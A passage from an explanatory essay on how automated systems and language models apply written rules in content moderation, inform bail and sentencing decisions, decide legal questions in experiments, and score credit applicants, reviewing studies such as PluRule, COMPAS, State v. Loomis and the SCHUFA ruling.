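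Suppose one policy bans all swearing and another bans only swearing at other participants. The parking comment breaks the first but not the second. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times, so it is wrong once. With up to 25 policies for each subject, a model can do well only by reading them.

On the team's own hate speech test, CoPE had an F1 of 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. On harassment, CoPE scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 30%, because GPT-4o found only 17% of the violations. The labels in these tests came from the same process as CoPE's training data, which favours CoPE. On Ethos, a hate speech dataset that other researchers had labelled, both models scored 84%. Matching GPT-4o is impressive for a model that can run on a single consumer-grade graphics card, although GPT-4o is now old.

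Step 4 could not catch cases where SafetyKit misread both wordings in the same way, because nobody reviewed matching labels. Chakrabarti and colleagues say a suitable policy is one that independent human readers apply almost identically, but the test in step 5 compared one AI system with itself.

They also avoided policies that require judging whether a claim is true or what its author intended. This makes consistent labels possible but excludes much of what makes moderation hard, including telling a threat from a joke.

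They write that, for training, it doesn't matter whether a policy's answers are wise. Balagopalan and colleagues wanted nearly the opposite, a model that reproduces people's judgment, including their leniency in close cases. A model like CoPE should be lenient only where the policy's text calls for it, so a forum whose moderators routinely let mild swearing pass would have to write that exception into its policy.

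### How well models apply the rules they are given

Identifying which of a community's rules a comment breaks is difficult even for strong models. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,371 cases in which a Reddit moderator publicly told someone that a comment broke a rule. It paired each comment with one from the same discussion that drew no such reply. The models received the community's rules and the conversation, and had to pick the broken rule or answer that none was broken.

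GPT-5.2 was right 58% of the time. Always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%, since half of the comments were compliant. The model identified the correct rule for 43% of violations and correctly cleared 73% of the compliant comments. It did best on rules that most communities share, scoring 69% on civility and 63% on self-promotion. It scored below 50% on rules about relevance, evidence and low effort. Giving it the conversation, the original post and its images improved its score by less than three points.

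The 58% understates how well GPT-5.2 would decide what to remove. In one example from a forum about Santa Monica, someone wrote that another user "must work for Dell" and then insulted a businessman. The moderator cited a rule against calling people paid shills, and GPT-5.2 cited the rule about respecting others. The benchmark counts GPT-5.2's answer as a mistake, although both would have acted on the comment.

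Some of the answers may also be wrong. Moderators may never have seen some of the comments labeled "compliant". Kachwala and colleagues also matched moderators' remarks from 2023 and earlier to rules downloaded in November 2025, and a few communities may have changed their rules in between.

Models also have difficulty allowing text that looks offensive but breaks no rule. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) had models judge 2,000 pieces of text under four sets of rules, each of which permitted anything it didn't ban. The rules for shopping reviews banned all insults, while those for a live chat about video games banned only a few kinds. When GPT-4.1 flagged a violation, it was right 72% of the time under the shopping rules and 51% under the gaming rules. Dong and colleagues conclude that offensive words can lead models to disregard the stated rule.

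That may be true, but precision would fall under the gaming rules anyway, because fewer texts violate them. Suppose a model always catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of everything else. If 1,000 of the 2,000 texts are violations, 900 of its 1,100 flags are right, or 82%. If only 300 are violations, 270 of its 610 flags are right, or 44%, even though it follows the rules just as well. The answers also came largely from a committee of three language models, and people settled the cases on which all three disagreed.

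A better test is whether a model changes its verdict on the same text when the rule changes. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) ran this test with three rules, one each against offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions for causing harm. When the correct answers under the intent and instructions rules differed, models often gave the same answer for both. They also flagged joking or quoted language as offensive wording too readily and tended to miss hostile intent in mild language.

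Combined labels had hidden GPT-5.2's weakness on the rule about intent. On a collection of online comments, the model caught 92% of those that the original labels marked as unsafe in any way, but only 33% of those that violated the intent rule. Its accuracy on that rule was still 91%, because violations were rare.

The correct answers in this study came from a system much like the engineer's if-then statement. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the rules, and a formula turned the scores into labels. For harmful intent, the formula was

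violation = harmful theme > 3 AND approval > 3 AND (approval − neutrality) > 2

A model could therefore judge a comment as a thoughtful person would and still be marked wrong because it disagreed with the formula. Zhang and colleagues report that people who checked a sample substantially agreed with the labels, so the formula probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 92% and 33%, but it may explain some of it.

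*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in these studies on the steps between reading a policy and reaching a verdict. Each of its 2,166 cases combines an image with text, and its policies contain exceptions. For example, a platform might ban an image of a graphic injury posted to shock people but allow it in a medical lesson. If nothing shows why the image was posted, the correct answer is that the case can't be decided yet.

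| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find which of the policy's conditions a case meets | 56.8 | 68.8 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Work out how the conditions affect one another | 55.5 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 86.7 |
| Recognize whether there is enough information to decide | 51.7 | 38.6 | 58.6 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the missing context is supplied | 64.0 | 62.6 | 67.1 | 91.5 |
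| Decide correctly under every context given for a case | 30.0 | 28.5 | 34.7 | 84.2 |

The first four rows give F1 averaged over the possible answers, so rare answers count as much as common ones. The last row gives the percentage of cases and has the widest gap, which suggests that models often reach a plausible verdict without accounting for how the context should change it. Giving the models a list of the policy's conditions and their relations slightly improved most models' results on the third task but worsened GPT-5.4's.

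The human scores came from only two experts and covered only a subset of the cases. More than half of the cases lacked information by design, a larger share than a forum would see. The developers have since released newer models. But these tests all indicate that a model given a policy in its prompt may not base its verdict on that policy. A forum can check for this with little effort by reversing one of its rules and seeing which verdicts change.

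### Strict rules and loose enforcement

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle most of a decision in advance, from standards, which leave more to whoever applies them. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Rules are more predictable, but standards work better in cases nobody foresaw.

Large platforms have good reason to write their policies as rules. Thousands of reviewers have to reach the same decisions, so platforms mostly forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion, according to Chakrabarti and colleagues. Policy teams then add a clause for each new kind of hard case, which makes the policies longer and more exact.

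A conventional classifier trained on those reviewers' decisions works more like a vague standard. In effect, it removes posts that are similar enough to past removals. A user may read a policy with a dozen exceptions and find one that covers her post, but the classifier does not check posts against the exceptions. She gets neither the predictability of a rule nor the individual consideration that a standard is meant to provide.

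A classifier with enough examples may learn the exceptions well without reading them, and OpenAI's experience suggests that it can still be more accurate than a model that reads the policy. That accuracy is a good reason to use a classifier for spam, where few people want to argue about the wording, but a weaker one for a post about politics or religion, whose author needs to know which rule she broke in order to appeal.

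Policy-reading models could bring enforcement closer to the written rules, since a moderator can compare the cited rule with the post. The benchmarks suggest that these models still partly follow a general sense of what is offensive. But a more literal model would remove comments that break a rule's wording but that most people would keep. Many of Barnoy's users wanted such comments tolerated. A forum can write more exceptions, which makes its policy even longer, or send close cases to people who are allowed to use judgment.

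Kachwala and colleagues note that X, YouTube and Meta increasingly rely on automated detection alongside human moderators. But Hartmann and colleagues report that since 2024, platforms have loosened their content rules, dismantled safety teams and cut moderation staff, which leaves fewer people to correct the software's mistakes.

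## Bail and sentencing

Moderation software increasingly gives verdicts under a written policy, but courts mostly use an older kind of system that forecasts what a person will do and leaves the verdict to a judge. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) distinguishes the output of such a system from the "consequential decision" that somebody makes after consulting it. The gap is fairly narrow at a bail hearing and much wider at sentencing.

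In many places, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit a new crime. Records of earlier defendants help with that estimate, but the judge must also decide how much risk to accept. Suppose the defendant is a 20-year-old burglary suspect, and 30% of defendants with similar records miss a court date. Jailing ten such defendants would prevent about three from missing court and lock up about seven who would have come back. Whether that is worth doing depends on how bad a missed court date is compared with weeks in jail for someone who hasn't been convicted.

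Suppose the man pleads guilty, and a risk tool puts his chance of another arrest within two years at 60%. What the judge should do with that number depends on the purpose of the sentence.

| Aim of the sentence | What the judge needs to know | Where it points for this man |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | How serious the burglary was and how much he is to blame | A fairly short sentence, if the judge thinks young people are less blameworthy; the 60% is irrelevant |
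| Incapacitation | How likely he is to commit crimes if he is free | A long prison term |
| Rehabilitation | What would make him less likely to offend | Perhaps probation with drug treatment, if that works for people like him; the 60% doesn't show whether it does |

A perfect forecast would still leave the judge to choose among these aims. It would not measure what the man deserves at all.

His age makes the conflict worse. Being 20 raises his risk score, because young people reoffend more often, but many judges treat youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who shortens his sentence because he is young and then lengthens it because of his score may be counting his age both ways without knowing it. *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), from the advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, warns of this kind of inconsistency and cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges said they were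 "very familiar" with the risk tool they used, while 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it.

### What COMPAS predicts

The best-known tool is COMPAS, a commercial product that courts have consulted for more than a million US defendants, according to *Psychological AI*. It uses more than 130 inputs, and outsiders don't know how it combines them. Its developer built the general reoffending scale to predict a new arrest within two years. The tool reports a grade from 1 to 10, which ranks the defendant against a comparison group. A grade of 8 means the defendant scored higher than about 70% of that group, not that he has an 80% chance of reoffending.

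Arrest is also only a proxy for crime. Police leave many crimes unsolved and arrest some innocent people. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people released in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and that police catch half of the reoffenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The records will show 20 reoffenders per 100 people released in the first and 10 in the second. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and the next year's arrests will appear to confirm the rating.

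The inputs have a similar problem. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) notes that a person's number of prior convictions is likely to reflect racial differences in policing and prosecution as much as criminal activity. Predicting only arrests for violent crime would reduce the influence of minor offences, for which police have more choice about whom to arrest. But violent crimes are rarer, so the model would have fewer examples to learn from.

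Researchers disagree about how well COMPAS predicts even arrests. *Psychological AI* reports that it does no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. That result came from an experiment by Dressel and Farid, in which people saw little information about each defendant and received feedback on their accuracy. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* replicated the finding, but COMPAS and similar tools identified reoffenders better than people did when more information was available. Judges usually have a lot of information about a defendant and seldom get prompt feedback, so the second comparison seems closer to a real court.

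### What the Wisconsin court allowed

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors had also linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not challenge a secret formula and that he had a right to an individual sentence.

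In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the tool. They may consider a score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and what conditions to set. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison a person or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain scores must also carry warnings, including that the developer keeps the formula secret and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders as riskier than it should.

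The court tried to separate the forecast from the punishment, but its two lists overlap. If a low score can keep one burglar out of prison, a higher score is part of the reason another is sent there. Requiring judges to give reasons independent of the score may not help much, because they can nearly always find some in the file.

### Forecasting better than judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an algorithm could choose whom to jail before trial better than New York City judges did. The main obstacle was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. A judge may have jailed a man because he made threats in the courtroom, which the data don't record. The algorithm might rate him as low-risk because released men with similar records behaved well, and there is no outcome to check that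 rating against.

The solution relied partly on the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. Researchers can have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and treat those ten as jailed. They can check whether each of the remaining 80 missed court, because the lenient judge released them all. If 10 of these 80 missed court, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

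This comparison only tests jailing additional people. Evaluating a policy that also frees people whom judges jailed requires estimating how those people would have behaved if released.

In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" in the main New York analysis means failing to appear in court, because that was the risk state law required judges to consider. Other categories, including violent crime, also fell, and the researchers found that a policy could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

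Kleinberg and colleagues warn that judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as violent crime and racial inequity. The researchers could check those two concerns, but not every reason a judge might have. For example, a judge might not want a single mother to lose her children over a shoplifting charge. If the judge releases her and she misses court, her release counts as a poor forecast in the study, even though the judge may have estimated the risk correctly and accepted it.

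*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. This is strong evidence against trusting judges' hunches about who will misbehave, but weaker evidence that their decisions were wrong.

### What judges in Virginia did with the scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. The state wanted to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to permit longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges had to consider the scores but kept the final say, whereas a simulation assumes that somebody follows the algorithm.

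Stevenson and Doleac compared nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for diversion (a sentence without jail or prison) with those who just missed the cutoff. The two groups were nearly identical apart from the recommendation, so it probably caused any difference in their sentences. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore took some notice of the scores, but fewer than half of all the people the tool recommended for diversion received it.

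Judges departed from the recommendations most clearly for young defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how the scores changed young defendants' sentences relative to those of older defendants, and simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

| | Actual effect on young defendants | If judges had always complied |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison, relative to older defendants | Up 4 percentage points | Up 15 percentage points |
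| Length of sentence, relative to older defendants | Up 12% | Up 53% |

The scores made young people worse off, but the judges prevented most of the increase that the tool would have produced.

The tool shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones, without changing the overall number of nonviolent offenders Virginia incarcerated. If this had locked up more of the people likely to reoffend, it should have reduced crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that crime fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

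The researchers considered three explanations. One was that prison made high-risk people more likely to offend later, which would have cancelled out the benefit, but in the data incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Another was that the tool predicted badly. Even a model the researchers built explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, although both it and the tool could still sort many defendants into higher and lower risk.

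The third explanation was that judges had been making fewer forecasting mistakes than earlier studies suggested, and were pursuing other aims. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version of the study, describes the judges' departures as systematic and "suggestive of alternative objectives". The pattern doesn't prove what the judges were thinking, because judges who distrusted the scores of young defendants would have behaved much the same. But the law's long tradition of punishing the young less is a simple explanation for the departures. Stevenson and Doleac expect the same leniency toward young defendants at bail hearings, which would mean that Kleinberg and colleagues overestimated how much an algorithm could improve bail decisions.

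Judges' discretion sometimes worked against disadvantaged defendants. Racial disparities did not measurably change in Virginia as a whole, but they grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges in those courts were more lenient towards white defendants with the same high score. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants and saw risk estimates for some of them. Adding the estimate reduced the chance of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, and raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%.

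Sentences for sex offenders became shorter on average after the change, even though the guidelines let a high score justify a longer sentence and did not recommend a shorter one for a low score. Judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends is much worse for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have protected judges from political criticism when they gave the lenient sentences they already favoured.

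### Language models that decide the case

Some systems go beyond risk scores and try to answer the question the judge has to decide. Earlier ones mostly predicted what a court would decide. For example, *Artificial intelligence and real decisions* describes a system that used patterns in the European Court of Human Rights' earlier judgments to predict, with 79% accuracy, whether the court would find a violation. A language model can instead read the briefs and the law and write a decision.

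In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In the case, an officer appealed his conviction for helping an army that committed war crimes. The legal issue was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes.

In the experiment, half of the participants received a precedent that supported upholding the conviction, and the rest received one that supported reversing it. Separately, some read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others about one who mocked the tribunal. The defendant's later conduct was supposed to be legally irrelevant.

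GPT-4o followed precedent more than the judges did, and the defendant's character made no significant difference to its decisions. The contrast was clearest when the precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 91% of students and only 40% of judges. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a model trained on their opinions would have trouble learning how sympathy affected their decisions.

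Precedent only partly determined the model's decisions. Judging from the reported figures, it still upheld about three quarters of the convictions when the precedent favoured reversal. It also worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the full texts were too long for it. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully disagree with them.

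Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. It mentioned the defendant's good deeds but still dismissed them as irrelevant. When they asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the other.

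The follow-up, Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used newer models and a more ordinary dispute. A woman badly hurt in a car crash has suffered $750,000 in pain and other non-economic harm. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law doesn't. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court must use the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment treated as the state where both parties lived.

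| Court | Crash in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Crash in Nebraska, both live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (a fixed rule) | Kansas law: $250,000 | Nebraska law: $750,000 |
| South Dakota (a looser standard) | Nebraska law: $750,000 | Kansas law: $250,000 |

GPT-5 chose the answer in the table in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment chose it 52% of the time. Only some older models without built-in reasoning scored below the judges, by a small margin. Making one party more likeable had no significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges.

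The researchers read the law as requiring the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but the judges applied it in 31%. They avoided it more under South Dakota's standard than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman two thirds of her compensation, and used whatever freedom they had to avoid doing so. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the study had only 61 judges spread over eight versions of the case.

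### Is following the law more closely better judging?

Legal scholars call a judge who keeps to rules and precedent a formalist. Realists hold that judges do, and sometimes should, let morality and policy affect the result. A formalist would regard GPT-5's 100% as close to ideal, reasoning that the Kansas legislature chose the cap, people bought insurance with it in mind, and judges should not apply another state's law because they dislike the cap.

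Realists can answer that judges' resistance is one of the ways law improves. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, so other judges have shared the doubts of those in the experiment. If a model had simply applied every cap, those courts would have had no reason to reconsider them. Posner and Saran say that, if realists are right, a formalist model could even endanger the rule of law.

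But when a court strikes down a cap, it openly gives reasons that a higher court or a legislature can answer. A judge who avoids the cap by choosing Nebraska law gives them nothing comparable to answer. Under Wyoming's rule, which leaves little doubt about the answer, the formalists seem to have the better case.

South Dakota's standard gives the judge more discretion, and Posner and Saran, who designed the experiment, doubt that the standard always requires applying the law of the shared home state. GPT-5's perfect score under that standard therefore partly measures agreement with them.

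Both experiments asked a narrow legal question with a designated correct answer, after a court had settled the facts. Neither involved bail or sentencing. A judge sentencing the 20-year-old burglar usually has a wide range of lawful choices, and nobody can score a model's choice of two years over three without first deciding which aim of punishment should take priority.

### Should a machine decide?

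Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) is an edited debate speech in favour of machine judges by Zoe McCallum, a media and public lawyer. She was assigned a side, so the views may not be her own. She mainly argues that a machine would be consistent, quick and never tired, and could one day give reasons that reflect its actual processing better than a judge's reasons reflect the judge's thinking.

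Delay is probably her best argument. The backlog in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, reached 80,000 cases at the end of 2025, and some defendants and complainants wait three to five years for a trial. An innocent person who spends that time in jail, or under suspicion, has a strong interest in a faster decision. But a machine judge would help only to the extent that cases are held up by a shortage of judges' time rather than of lawyers or courtrooms.

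The evidence on tiredness is less secure. McCallum cites a well-known study in which parole boards granted parole far more often after a meal break, but she acknowledges in her notes that other researchers dispute it. One reanalysis used simulations to argue that the original study overestimated the effect.

Models can also be inconsistent. Posner and Saran cite research in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 decided who should win a legal dispute. When asked again, some models changed their answers to as many as half of the questions, even on settings meant to remove randomness. GPT-5's 200 identical results suggest that newer models are more consistent, at least on clear questions. But if every court used the same consistent model, its mistakes would be repeated in all of them, whereas disagreement between human judges can alert an appeal court that something is wrong.

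Judges who were swayed by sympathy wrote only about precedent, which shows that human explanations are not always reliable. Models' explanations can be just as misleading, so for now the argument about giving reasons favours neither side.

Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) summarizes an argument by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of a good judge. Besides knowing the law, such a judge should recognize the individuality and dignity of the people in the case, use emotion to understand their situation, and have imagination. Smuha calls these "inherently human virtues". A risk score seems to lack them almost by definition, since it rates a defendant by what happened to other people with similar records.

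The war-crimes experiment shows the risk in relying on such virtues. Judges who responded to a defendant's remorse may have understood him better, or they may just have liked him more, and liking a defendant is not a legal ground for acquitting him. Smuha thinks generative AI could strengthen or weaken judges' imagination and understanding, depending on how courts design and use it.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, believes AI can help to manage and summarize large volumes of material but should never displace the "fundamentally human role of judging" (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*).

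One reason for that view is that, however accurate a machine is, someone the state locks up may be owed a decision by a person who has considered his case and can be made to answer for it. Relatedly, Scantamburlo and colleagues think legitimacy requires that the public can criticize and question a decision as well as trust it. But a defendant whose bail hearing lasts three minutes gets little consideration from a human judge, and he might reasonably prefer a machine that is more likely to release him. Letting people choose between a judge and a machine could work for a dispute over an unpaid bill, where only the two parties have much at stake. It is a poor solution for sentencing, because victims and the public also have an interest in who decides and why.

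### What the authorities permit

Official rules mostly allow AI to assist a judge but reserve the decision for a person. Wisconsin's limits on COMPAS do this, as did Virginia's guidelines. The EU's AI Act permits such assistance as a high-risk use, but its preamble states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. China's Supreme People's Court told lower courts in December 2022 that AI may support judges but must not decide cases in their place.

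These rules determine who signs the decision, but they don't ensure that the signer makes it. Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations for diversion, but a busier or more cautious judge could adopt every recommendation and still comply with the same rule. A court could measure how much judges are influenced by having them record a provisional decision in a random sample of cases before they see the score or the model's draft, and then checking how often, and for which defendants, they change it.

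## Lending

A lender that forecasts default has several advantages over a court that forecasts crime. The lender records every missed payment itself, whereas a court learns only about crimes that lead to an arrest. Borrowers who get into trouble often do so within months, so the lender soon finds out how good its forecasts were. It can also express most of its gains and losses in money.

### How a credit score learns

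The developer of a credit score starts with loans from several years ago. For each loan, she collects what the lender knew when the borrower applied, such as income, existing debts and earlier late payments. She adds an outcome label, typically whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within a year or two. A common method, logistic regression, gives each fact a weight and adds up the results:

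log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of default and each *x* is a fact about the applicant. Training finds the values of *a* and the *b*s that best fit the old loans. Lenders usually convert *p* into points, with more points for safer applicants.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU described how the German credit agency SCHUFA scores people. The agency assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes she will behave as the group did. A 10% risk of default therefore means that about ten in a hundred similar borrowers defaulted.

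Applicants whom the lender refused, like the jailed defendants in bail data, have no outcome to learn from. Suppose 1,000 people with almost no credit history applied last year. The lender approved 100 of them because its staff knew them as reliable customers, and 5 defaulted. A model trained on those loans will estimate a 5% risk of default for anyone with so little history, although the other 900 may be much riskier. The error can also go the other way. If the lender has always refused freelancers, it has no record of any who repaid, so it can't detect its mistaken refusals the way it detects mistaken approvals, from its losses.

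Developers can estimate the missing outcomes from approved applicants who look similar, but this assumes the lender had no other reason for its refusals. They can also check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, though those loans may have had different terms. The most reliable method is to approve a random sample of applicants the lender would normally refuse. Suppose a $100 loan earns the lender $8 if the borrower repays and costs it $60 if the borrower defaults. If 15% of the sample default, the lender loses an average of $2.20 per $100, so 200 test loans of $1,000 would cost it $4,400. About 30 borrowers would also default on loans the lender expected to be unprofitable.

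### One forecast and three cut-offs

The same two amounts determine which loans are profitable. If a repaid loan brings a gain *G* and a default brings a loss *L*, then by the error-cost formula lending is worthwhile when

p < G / (G + L)

The result depends on whose gains and losses the lender counts. Suppose a default also does $40 of harm to the borrower, through collection fees and a damaged credit record, and a borrower who repays gains $12 from the loan.

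| What counts | Gain if the borrower repays | Loss if she defaults | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's profit | 8 | 60 | 8/68 = 11.8% |
| Also the harm to borrowers who default | 8 | 100 | 8/108 = 7.4% |
| Also the benefit to borrowers who repay | 20 | 100 | 20/120 = 16.7% |

An applicant with a 10% risk gets the loan under the first and third rows but not the second. One with a 15% risk gets it only under the third. Each applicant's forecast is the same in every row, and more repayment data would not show which row to use.

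At the 15% risk in the third row, the loan is worth $2 to the lender and borrower together, but the lender loses $2.20, so there is also the question of who should cover that loss. A private lender won't make many such loans unless it charges more or somebody subsidizes it. To break even by charging more, it would have to earn about $10.60 from each borrower who repays, which would reduce that borrower's benefit by $2.60. The higher payments may also make default more likely.

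### Which facts may count

*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) describes a case in which a Finnish tribunal had to decide which facts a bank could use when offering credit for online purchases. The bank scored applicants by how common bad credit records were among people of the same gender, first language, age and place of residence. It didn't ask about income. It refused credit to a man who would have received it if he had been a woman.

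The tribunal accepted that the bank could assess creditworthiness to protect its business. But it said the bank had to look at the applicant's own credit behaviour, income and assets, rather than rely solely on statistics about other people. It prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine.

Taken literally, the tribunal's reasoning would threaten nearly all credit scoring, since even a score based on income relies on how other people with that income repaid. A more workable reading is that the facts themselves must bear on the applicant's ability to repay, as her debts do. Her first language only identifies her group. The tribunal also objected to using place of residence because the bank had no evidence that living in an area showed anything about a particular resident's ability to repay.

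German law is more permissive about addresses. A lender may use a score that combines addresses with other data, provided that the addresses are demonstrably relevant and the person has been told. The law is stricter about unpaid bills. An agency can count a debt if, for example, a court has confirmed it or the debtor has acknowledged it, but it generally can't count a disputed bill just because a company says the customer owes it.

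Sometimes the law excludes facts that help predict default. When a German court released people from their remaining debts, credit agencies kept a record of it for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted it after six months. *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2023) reports that court's ruling that the agencies could not keep these records longer than the register did. The release is meant to let people take part in economic life again, which a bad score would obstruct even if it were accurate.

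Using other facts is lawful but may still seem unfair. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of refusing to lend to people because they use an Android phone. UK law doesn't prohibit this, because neither spending habits nor poverty is a protected characteristic.

### Equal cut-offs or equal chances

In 2023, US lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for a common type of home loan and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants, according to *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites research in which disparities remained after accounting for credit score, income, debt and loan size.

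A lender with accurate scores and a single cut-off can still produce a gap between two groups of applicants. Suppose it lends $100 to everyone in either group with a default risk below 11.8%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 4% risk | 1,000 | 500 |
| Applicants with a 20% risk | 300 | 600 |
| Applicants who would repay | 960 + 240 = 1,200 | 480 + 480 = 960 |
| Of those, share approved | 960/1,200 = 80% | 480/960 = 50% |

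Applicants with the same risk get the same decision regardless of group. But an applicant who would repay has a 50% chance of approval in Group B, compared with 80% in Group A.

To give both an 80% chance, the lender could approve 360 of the higher-risk applicants in Group B. Of these, 288 would repay and 72 would default. The lender would lose $2,016, about a quarter of its $7,920 profit. On the earlier figures for benefit and harm, the borrowers would gain $576 in total, but the 72 who defaulted, all in Group B, would be worse off. The lender could also equalize the chances at 50% by refusing 375 low-risk people in Group A, which would help nobody.

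Whether a single cut-off is fair depends partly on why the risks differ. Sargeant and Magnusson distinguish true differences in risk from errors in estimating it, and argue that lenders are responsible for the errors. Suppose the lender knows little about the 600 higher-risk people in Group B, and with better records would find that 300 have a 5% risk and 300 have a 35% risk. It could then lend to the 300 with a 5% risk at a profit, and the share of Group B's good borrowers who got loans would rise from 50% to almost 80%, with the same cut-off for everyone.

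If the difference is real, the lender has to choose between the two kinds of equality, and the law may restrict that choice. In the UK, accepting a higher default risk from one racial group would probably be direct discrimination against everyone else, and good motives are no defence to that. Age is a partial exception, because financial firms may use it to price risk.

### A loan the borrower can barely afford

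Under a default label, every borrower who pays on time counts as a success, including one who skips meals to do it. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a month, spends $1,750 on essentials and wants a loan with payments of $200. She has never missed a payment, so her score puts her risk of default at 4%, well below all three cut-offs. The loan would leave her $50 a month for unexpected expenses.

If repaying would do the borrower $10 of harm instead of $12 of good, a repaid loan would produce a combined loss of $2. Even a very low default risk would then not justify the loan for someone who counts her interests as well as the lender's. But she may need the money for a car to get to work, and a refusal may send her to a more expensive lender. She probably knows more about her needs and alternatives than the bank does, which is a reason to let her decide, unless she has underestimated the harm the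 payments will do her.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 2026, requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. Lenders must consider the consumer's income and expenses. A forecast of the lender's losses doesn't by itself show whether a loan is in the consumer's interest. To build a model that judges this, a developer would need other labels, such as whether borrowers fell behind on rent or had to borrow again to make their payments.

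### When European law treats a score as a decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its clients made the actual decisions.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application.

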